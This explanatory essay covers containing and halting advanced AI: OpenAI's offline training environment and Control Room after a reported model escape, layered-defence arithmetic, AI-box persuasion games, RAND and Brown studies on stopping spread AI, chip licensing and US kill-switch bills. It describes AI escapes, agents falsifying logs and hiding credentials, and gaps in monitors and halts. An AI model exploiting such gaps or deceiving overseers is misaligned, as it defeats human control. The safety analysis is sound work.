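The container then only has to hold a system while people are still finding their mistakes. But companies now train new models every few months, so the container nearly always holds an untested model, which is usually more capable than the last.

The software available in 2017 for isolating programs was not good enough even for modest containment. In every major product that Babcock and colleagues examined, a critical flaw had been discovered within the previous two years. They thought engineers could probably fix all the flaws that a human could find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They therefore proposed combining several dissimilar mechanisms with intrusion detection.

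The other constraint was how much containment hinders research. The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues divided containment into light, medium and heavy. Light containment is about as much trouble for a developer as adopting a new software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment severely reduces the AI's usefulness. They thought light measures were enough for the research of the time but probably not for an AI with a demonstrated ability to improve itself. The 2017 guidelines warn that burdensome measures can also weaken security, because a researcher who runs into a limitation may disable something critical to get around it.

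### OpenAI's rebuilt training environment

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began its rebuilding by pausing its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It soon restored a narrower way of executing code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, many were still on hold, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

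The biggest change was to take training offline, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, calls "building an offline world". Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the models now use a stored copy of the web. A model can still practise looking things up, but anything it enters into a form on a stored page doesn't reach a real website. OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has developed stronger security. It says complete isolation is not yet feasible because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Each of those connections is a possible way out, so the offline environment needs other layers of security.

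Two of these layers separate programs from each other and from networks. OpenAI requires a strong sandbox, a closed-off environment, for any code a model has written and for other software that a model's output could compromise. It designed the network barriers so that compromising one program is not enough to reach the internet or the company's other networks. It also cut back permissions that had stayed on when nobody needed them, and removed potentially vulnerable services that different workloads had shared. Shared services are particularly dangerous because one flaw can weaken several layers at once.

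OpenAI then told its strongest models to try to escape. They processed hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and found weaknesses. The company contributed fixes to the open-source software involved and added new ways to detect hidden communication. Babcock and colleagues had proposed a similar test in 2016, with a human security researcher in the AI's place.

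It is encouraging that OpenAI found the weaknesses before a model used them without being instructed to. But a design with several layers, built by people who had just been through an escape, still had weaknesses. Nobody knows how many are left, and OpenAI accepts that more powerful models may find others.

Kitson also reported that OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security. The company can check this in a staged test, because it ordered the attempts and can count any that the monitors missed, but it has no such count for attempts a system makes without being told to.

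The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This is probably medium containment under the 2016 classification, and a company in close competition with others has an obvious reason to want it cheaper.

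The strictest isolation applies only during research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.

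This follows the 2017 idea of containment as a tool for testing. It makes sense to be strictest when the developers know least about a model. But a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests would leave the container with the company's approval. After that, the safeguards are mostly the monitors and the ability to stop the model.

### Halting a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the halt works. When a monitor finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job tries to use the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and blocks it. The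 halt can be delayed because this software temporarily stores recent permissions, so a job can continue briefly on an old one. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This is a good answer to the old worry that a clever system would disable its off switch, because an AI that sabotaged Control Room would stop itself. However, an ordinary fault can also halt research.

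The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job, and the steps before that can take much longer. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. A response that meets these targets could therefore take up to an hour and 35 seconds, which is long enough for a capable agent to do a great deal.

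OpenAI has since shortened the response time for the clearest cases. EconoTimes reported that if a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. People may still have to decide whether to pause the work when the behaviour is ambiguous, and in those cases a better monitor would save more time than a faster halt.

Control Room now covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. Customer products run on separate infrastructure and have their own emergency arrangements. The system works by refusing requests, so it has no effect on a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, whose requests would not go to OpenAI. Refusing a model's next request also might not stop a program the model had already started.

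### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a container has four layers and a particular AI has a 30% chance of getting through each of them. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all four fail is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81%.

So four rather poor layers make a container that holds more than 99% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance of a single flaw that defeats every layer. The container then fails either because that flaw exists, or because it doesn't exist and all four layers fail separately:

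0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081 = 0.107, or about 10.7%.

The possibility of a shared flaw has made failure 13 times as likely. With *n* layers, a chance *p* of getting through each, and a chance *c* of a flaw shared by all of them, the chance of failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the chance of failure can never fall below *c*.

| Number of layers | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
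|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30.7% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 9.9% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The first few layers are worth having in every column. Even with a 10% chance of a shared flaw, a second layer halves the risk. After about four layers, making the layers more independent lowers the risk far more than adding new ones. Going from four layers to eight lowers the risk in the last column from 10.7% to 10.0%, while keeping four layers and reducing the chance of a shared flaw from 10% to 1% lowers it to 1.8%.

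These percentages are only illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Shared flaws could arise because two sandboxes run on the same operating system, or because one administrator's account controls both the network barrier and the monitor. Using AI models to guard other AI models is a newer source. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, because this would let the defences improve along with the systems they contain. That is a strong argument, since human guards will not get faster every few months. But if the same company trains the guard model and the contained model on similar data, both may have the same blind spots, and the contained model may be good at predicting what the guard will overlook. Using a guard from a different developer would probably help, although models from different companies also share much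 of their training text.

The calculation so far covers a single attempt. A system that could try again and again, with a fresh 0.81% chance each time, would eventually get out. Detection changes this. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting the staff, and they then shut the system down for good, its chance of ever getting out is

0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.9919 × 0.5) = 0.016, or about 1.6%.

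If each failed attempt has only a 10% chance of being detected, the figure rises to about 7.5%. A cautious system would do better than either figure, because it would make only the attempts it expected to go unnoticed. Even so, the isolation layers would lose much of their value without monitoring, since they mainly provide time to catch the system trying.

### Safety cases

Someone has to judge whether all these layers together are good enough for a particular model. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. In September OpenAI said that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds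 complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of those industries.

A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company's computers. Three narrower claims, each needing its own evidence, could support it: the model is unlikely to try, it would probably fail if it did, and staff would notice and stop it in time. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask for similar evidence, covering the model's training, the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, and live monitoring. The guidelines also tighten the rule on alerts, so that a training job pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time.

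A written safety case is easier to criticise. Under the guidelines, another member of staff looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every run that depends on it.

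The method is weaker for AI because a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of records about how a part wears out, but evidence that a container held one model is much weaker evidence about its successor. A safety case can show this gap in the evidence, but reviewers still have to decide how much it matters. The people who approve OpenAI's training runs also work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. The guidelines partly address this conflict by giving auditors and an internal oversight body access to the documents, and by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

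### The human gatekeeper

Any design that lets people grant an AI more access has to take into account that those people may decide badly. The best-known evidence comes from Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, which he began in 2002 to answer people who said they would never let a boxed AI out.

One person played the AI and another played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, or longer if agreed in advance. The gatekeeper had to keep talking until the time was up, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or other rewards from outside the game. A release counted only if the gatekeeper granted it knowingly, so a trick of wording was not enough. Afterwards the players announced the result but kept the conversation secret.

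Yudkowsky won the first two games. By his own later account, he then played three more against people who had put up thousands of dollars, won one, lost two, and stopped. Even if the players had been a random sample, three releases in five games would be statistically compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were volunteers who had become interested in the question, so the result is even harder to apply to anyone else.

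The secrecy is a more serious problem, because without transcripts nobody else can tell whether the gatekeepers treated the danger as real, or whether training would have helped them. The experiments also differ from a real case. A real gatekeeper would know that a mistake might be catastrophic, which ought to make refusal easier, but a real system might have months instead of hours and might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

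To make persuasion harder, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose in a RAND report that several people should have to consent. Armed forces use the same principle when they require two people to authorise using a nuclear weapon. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person. If three people must agree and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%.

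However, people's failures are unlikely to be fully independent. Colleagues may share the same training, deadline and employer, and the third person asked may agree mainly because the first two did. Suppose the AI has a one-in-four chance of finding an approach that works on 80% of people, and otherwise persuades nobody. Its chance with any one person is still 20%, but its chance with all three is 0.25 × 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 12.8%, which is 16 times the 0.8% chance if their failures were independent.

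Requiring several people still helps in this less favourable example, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them refuses and can report the attempt. An organisation could make the decisions more independent by choosing people from different employers, having them decide before they confer, and keeping some of them from any contact with the system. OpenAI's vetoes already have part of this structure, since each senior reviewer can stop a training run alone. But the reviewers share an employer and read the same safety case, so a convincing error in that document could mislead all of them. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the risk.

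Every additional veto also makes it more likely that someone will block a safe request. If three reviewers each refuse 10% of safe requests, and they err independently, together they will block about 27%. A company that finds this too expensive may pressure its reviewers to approve more, and reviewers under the same pressure are more likely to make the same mistake.

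## Feasibility studies of stopping a system that has spread

Once a rogue AI has copied itself onto computers around the world, shutting down the data centre where it started is no longer enough. Analysts at RAND and Brown University have examined what officials could still do, and neither group found a measure that officials could rely on. The RAND study covers drastic measures with global reach, and the Brown study covers the much smaller step of cutting the electricity to a building where a dangerous system is running.

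### The worst case

In his November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the continuity of the US government. This AI could act in the physical world as well as online and keep running without human maintenance. He looked for technical measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and assessed three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system.

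He left out cutting power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI, although he expected these to be critical parts of an overall strategy. He also dropped military strikes on power or computing facilities because they seemed, on a first look, hard to carry out globally. His verdicts are therefore of little help in judging how to stop an AI that is still in a few known places.

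### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires on the ground below. The aim would be to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which can permanently damage small components connected to it.

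But most of the computers that matter are indoors. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up only 50 volts. Large data centres, which would be the main targets, may be particularly well shielded. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against a pulse. Vermeer concluded that nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

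A pulse also covers less ground than people might expect. One detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

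(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

These would have to go off at intervals, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long. Any copy of the AI in the other nine-tenths of the world would escape the strongest fields.

Vermeer listed four assumptions that would all have to hold. The pulse would have to disable enough equipment, and the United States would need enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them. The attack would also have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting. This last assumption is doubtful, because people would lose much of their own power and communications, while the AI might have backups or shielded robots.

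The last assumption is that other nuclear powers would not retaliate. An American attack on their infrastructure would look to them like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could try to explain its intentions beforehand, but negotiating with every nuclear power would take time, and the pulse's main attraction was that one country could use it quickly without asking anyone.

Vermeer considered it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly for a global attack. If the authorities know where the AI is, they have better options, such as cutting the power to that region; otherwise, they would have to cover most of the world. A pulse would therefore make sense in very few situations.

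### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considered disrupting the system that chooses routes for traffic or the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting cables and equipment.

The internet's redundancy makes all three difficult. The internet has no central switch, and traffic can usually take another route when a link breaks. Roughly 200,000 separately run networks set their own routes. The US government would need simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign. Automatic systems might also treat the disruption as a fault and repair it.

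The directory is a more practical target for a government acting alone, because most of the organisations at the top of it are American and the rest are in allied countries. But many other computers keep copies of its entries, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers, so a rogue AI might not need it and could store the addresses it wanted instead.

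Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but Vermeer judged that nobody could disconnect the whole internet in time to matter. The internet has more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and large technology companies' private links. Even disconnecting just the exchange sites would involve thousands of people at hundreds of locations, and nearly every country would have to agree. Because traffic is unevenly spread, a partial disconnection could slow it severely, but some would still get through.

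Slowing it down could still be useful. Suppose the AI's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 billion bits per second, one copy takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the link slows to 10 million bits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days. But a one-kilobyte message between two existing copies would still need less than a thousandth of a second of transmission time. A badly degraded internet would therefore hinder the AI's spread far more than its coordination.

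Vermeer thought that disrupting routes or the directory might be feasible, at least for a while, but that a very capable AI might manage without either. Even a completely successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

### AI tools against a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option was to send other AI systems after the rogue one. He considered two kinds, both highly speculative. "Digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. He compared them to an invasive pest in an ecosystem. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete copies of the rogue system.

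Both tools would have to break into computers on a very large scale. Vermeer found it reasonable to assume that developers could build this ability, because a rogue AI that had spread so widely would presumably have it already. Making the tools effective without losing control of them would be harder.

Digital vermin would need to modify themselves, since the rogue AI could probably learn to recognise and remove a program that never changed. But people might then be unable to remove the vermin after the crisis. A built-in off switch would help, unless the rogue AI found and used it first. Vermeer therefore described the switch as desirable but possibly optional.

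The same conflict is more serious for hunter/killer AI. To beat an adaptable opponent, it might need as much independence as the opponent has, but it would also have to remain under human control. Vermeer warned that these requirements may be incompatible. Waiting for human approval at every step could make the hunter too slow, but if it acted freely it could become a second rogue AI.

The hunter might have much more computing power than the rogue AI, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. Suppose the restrictions made the hunter a tenth as effective for a given amount of computing power. If effectiveness rises in proportion to computing power, a hunter with twenty times the rogue AI's computing power would still be twice as effective. This advantage would disappear if the rogue AI had already taken over large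 data centres.

Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse. He also suggested combining all three, using the tools to attack the rogue AI, a shutdown to limit its spread, and a pulse only as a last resort. But the measures could interfere with one another. A shutdown would cut off the tools as well as the rogue AI, and a pulse could destroy the data centres the tools ran on.

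### From global measures to local ones

Vermeer concludes from these verdicts that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, that planning with partners before a crisis would make other responses possible, and that prevention matters most.

The first conclusion depends partly on the question Vermeer asked. A measure that one country can take immediately, without preparation, has to be crude. If several countries had agreed beforehand how to isolate their own data centres, they could respond in many places at the same time and do less damage. Vermeer expected such a coordinated response to be more useful than a single global measure.

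Vermeer was also much more hopeful about local measures when Hall interviewed him for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026). He called a global cut-off "an almost impossible thing to do", but said a local one was probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He believed local interventions could have been enough for the incidents up to then. He was more worried that a company might not want to use its switch, because shutting down a system is costly and may help competitors.

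### Cutting the electricity

The Brown study, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines whether US authorities could stop an AI by cutting its electricity if nobody at the company had unplugged it. It covers the sites where models run for users, not those where developers train them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to notice.

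They describe a ladder of six responses and put the power cut at the top, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its access credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
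| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot respond, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry the traffic | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

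Every later step depends on somebody noticing the problem. Companies increasingly use AI monitors for this, with mixed results. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its monitors 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. These attacks may be harder to spot than ordinary misbehaviour, but a capable system trying to avoid detection would also choose ones that are hard to spot.

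Like the layers of a container, the steps are not independent safeguards. An AI that gave its developer false records could prevent detection, delay the cancellation of its credentials, and leave officials arguing about whether there was an emergency. Colgan and colleagues point out that an adversarial system would try to cause several failures at once. Multiplying the separate chances of failure would therefore make the sequence look safer than it is.

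### When a power cut might help

Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want the authority to cut power in a middle-range case, where a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and its developer cannot shut it down. The case for a power cut does not rest on an AI that threatens civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in such an emergency.

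In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model from its developer, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in a data centre that rents space to many customers. Under the licence, the developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the computers it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials that nobody has a full list of, and extracts money disguised as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent has been falsifying its logs.

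This is close to the intermediate case, because someone could still stop the agent by shutting down the right machines. Finding those machines may be difficult, even if investigators know which model is involved. They would have to trace the agent's activity to a firm, then to the computers that firm rents. Cutting power to the whole building would also shut down the machines of uninvolved customers.

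Cutting the grid supply may also fail because data centres have backup power to keep their computers running through an interruption. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. The operator could switch off the backup power, but an operator willing to do that could also shut down the computers, which would make the grid cut unnecessary. A grid cut is therefore least effective when the operator refuses to cooperate, which is when officials would be most likely to need it.

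The law also slows any response. The study's main finding is that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut an escaped AI's power quickly. If companies did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, where a judge could order an unwilling operator to shut down, but getting the order takes time. Colgan and colleagues call a power cut "at best a weak backstop".

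The delays add up. Suppose investigators take six hours to find the building, the court takes a day, and the site has enough backup fuel for two days. If the operator still refuses to cooperate after the order, the agent could keep running for

6 + 24 + 48 = 78 hours.

An agent with one terabyte of weights could send a full copy elsewhere in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second link. It would also need suitable computers there, which may be harder to obtain. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Their analysis applies only to agents that cannot move that quickly.

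This makes preparation more valuable for the middle-range case. Clear legal authority and an up-to-date emergency contact at each data centre could shorten the response by hours, but neither would help much against an agent that can move in minutes.

### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to build the cut-off into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. If the authorities withheld authorisation from a group of chips, an AI running on them would lose that computing power, whoever owned the building and even if it had a generator.

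One way to do this would be to send each chip a message with an expiry date and a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the issuer can produce. The chip would check the signature and refuse to work after the date had passed. Like OpenAI's Control Room, the system would fail closed, so an AI could not keep its chips running just by blocking messages from the authorities. It would need to forge a signature, steal the key used to sign the messages, or tamper with the chip.

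The length of the licence determines how quickly the cut-off works. If each licence lasts for a period *L*, and the authorities stop renewing licences at a random moment, a chip will keep running for *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. With 30-day licences, the average is 15 days. Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could need a signal every minute, which would cut the maximum delay to about a minute. But then a signalling failure lasting more than a minute could stop every chip that depended on the system, including those in hospitals. A sensible period would probably lie between these extremes, and different users might need different periods.

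Licensed chips are still a proposal, although versions of the technology exist. Scribner reported in September 2026 that, according to CNAS, today's systems would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips.

Chips already in use without a suitable mechanism would leave a gap for years. Even if 90% of the world's AI computing power eventually came under the scheme, a rogue AI might run on the other 10%. Licensing would still limit how many copies it could run and how fast they worked, which might make the remaining copies easier to deal with. The scheme would also give great power to whoever controlled the licences, and attackers would have a strong reason to target the signing key.

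### What the US bills would let the government order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most specific proposal in Congress to give the government clearer powers to halt AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July. It would require certain AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users, and suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, in proportion to the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu says a full shutdown would be a last resort.

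The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or hiding an action or ability from a monitoring system, even if nobody is harmed. Behaviour during structured safety tests does not count. These terms would let the government intervene early, but officials could disagree about whether a model had concealed something.

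The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the government would check that it had complied. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. For a company that earned $50 billion a year from its models, about $137 million a day, paying might be cheaper than stopping, so the bill would also let the Attorney General go to court.

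The bill would fit the Brown scenario poorly. As written, it covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and the model must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The medium-sized firm running the rogue agent would probably earn too little. The developer might be large enough, but its licence gave it no way to stop the agent. The bill might lead developers to keep a means of shutdown when they license models, and the Secretary could revise the definitions every year. Without such changes, an order could go to a company unable to carry it out.

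Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would shorten that to seven, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website. Either deadline could help officials learn from an incident but would be far too slow to help stop one that was spreading.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three later, broader proposals. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

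SAFE would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

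None of these bills is law. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in mid-September, and SAFE was only a discussion draft in December.

Passing one of them would settle some questions of authority, but an order would still have to reach someone who could carry it out. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider even the decision unsettled, because it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified. Either problem could delay a response even if the other were solved.

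### Evidence about untested measures

Nobody has tried to stop a rogue AI with a nuclear pulse, a global internet shutdown or a hunter/killer AI, so studies of these measures depend on reasoning about their assumptions. Some of that reasoning is more reliable than the rest. The estimate of 150 detonations follows from the area each pulse covers, so it would hold however clever the AI was. Whether a hunter/killer AI could defeat a rogue AI depends on the abilities of two systems that don't exist, so it can't be calculated today.

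A study on paper can often show that a plan won't work, because one missing requirement may be enough to make it fail. Showing that a plan will work is much harder, because every requirement has to be met, including any the analyst has not thought of. The evidence that the United States could not quickly and legally cut the power today is therefore fairly strong, though a new law or better preparation could change that. Vermeer's doubts about hunter/killer AI are more tentative.

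Some of the smaller measures could be tested safely. A data centre operator could time how long it takes to isolate one customer's machines, or check that the backup power goes off when it should. Engineers could let the licences expire on a small group of chips and see whether any kept running. Such tests could expose ordinary failures before an emergency, although they would not reproduce the actions of an intelligent opponent.

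Neither study covers a system running at several dozen sites in different countries when governments and companies have agreed in advance how to respond. Vermeer's advice to plan ahead would matter most in this case. But Vermeer excluded local measures and assumed no prior coordination, and Colgan and colleagues considered only US authority.

A coordinated response of this kind would be demanding. Suppose an AI is running at 50 known sites, and responders have a 95% chance of removing it from each one, independently of the others. Their chance of clearing all 50 in one attempt is

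0.95<sup>50</sup> = 0.077, or about 8%.

If they can find the remaining copies and try again with the same success rate, the chance that every site is clear rises to 88% after two rounds and to over 99% after three. These figures assume that the AI cannot spread between rounds, so even temporarily restricting its network access could determine whether they remove it or have to start again.

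## Emergency plans and the exercises that tested them

Responders could clear dozens of sites at once only if they had agreed beforehand who would act, in what order and on whose authority. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026, one of the most detailed attempts to work this out, is an outline for emergency planners. He accepts that it needs much more work before anyone could use it in a crisis. Role-playing exercises with government officials give some idea of where that work should start.

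### What kind of incident it is

Gruetzemacher first separates incidents by how hard it would be to regain control. If it would be extremely hard but possible, people need a plan for containing the system, neutralising it and recovering. If it would be impossible, no response plan can help, so the only useful work is preventing such incidents.

This distinction is more useful to planners than to responders, who would not know during an incident which situation they were in. Officials who wrongly concluded that control was permanently lost might give up while a response could still work.

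He then divides the extremely costly incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which are more varied. People might depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or can no longer agree to switch it off. A group of AI agents might also start coordinating in a way nobody planned and use up electricity or drain money from financial markets before anyone could intervene.

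A fast accident should stop once somebody disconnects the systems from one another, but an adversary will adapt to whatever the responders do. Gruetzemacher therefore assigns circuit breakers to accidents and escalatory measures to adversaries. Nuclear reactors already shut down automatically when a safety reading passes its limit, and parts of an electricity grid disconnect when the frequency strays too far. He thinks engineers could install similar devices for AI now, with fairly little political difficulty. A company could limit how many decisions its agents make before a person has to confirm them, and a government could arrange for networks to split into separate sections. Tampering with the breaker should also disconnect the system, as it does with OpenAI's Control Room.

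Some national breakers would need new legal powers. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass his AI kill switch bill in the session between the November elections and January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Escalatory measures are politically harder to prepare because they need approval at the level of national security. Gruetzemacher models them on the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy, in which each step is more severe than the last and needs approval from someone more senior. He uses the ladder mainly to keep the response in proportion to the threat, whereas nuclear strategists use it partly to send signals to the enemy.

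Circuit breakers, the response paired with accidents, work badly against slowly growing dependence on AI. If a country takes fifteen years to hand its hospitals and power stations over to AI, there may be no particular day on which a breaker should trip. Switching everything off at the end would also do much more harm than at the beginning.

The right response to an adversarial AI depends on how capable it is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has just escaped could be easier to remove than a swarm of much less capable agents that had already spread across cloud services and household devices. A response team that considered only the AI's capability might therefore put its effort in the wrong place.

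### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Scale of the response | Example against an adversary | Example for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Isolate the machines running a rogue agent | A cut-off automatically stops a company's agents |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shut down a cloud region or split up networks | A regulator orders an emergency shutdown across several industries |
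| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cut electricity and stop factories | Several countries shut down systems together and disconnect shared infrastructure |

A Class 0 incident can still do a lot of damage. In his example, a rogue agent in one data centre creates and spreads malware that exploits many previously unknown software flaws. Staff notice and shut the agent down without needing to touch the wider network, but others then have to deal with the malware.

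He expects a sudden jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because an incident that outgrows one data centre will probably involve many copies or many cooperating agents and is therefore unlikely to stop at two or three sites. Without much more regulation, he argues, developers are the only people likely to be able to stop an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0, and he wants each developer to write its own plan for doing so.

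Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Closing a cloud region would do little against an AI that had moved to home computers.

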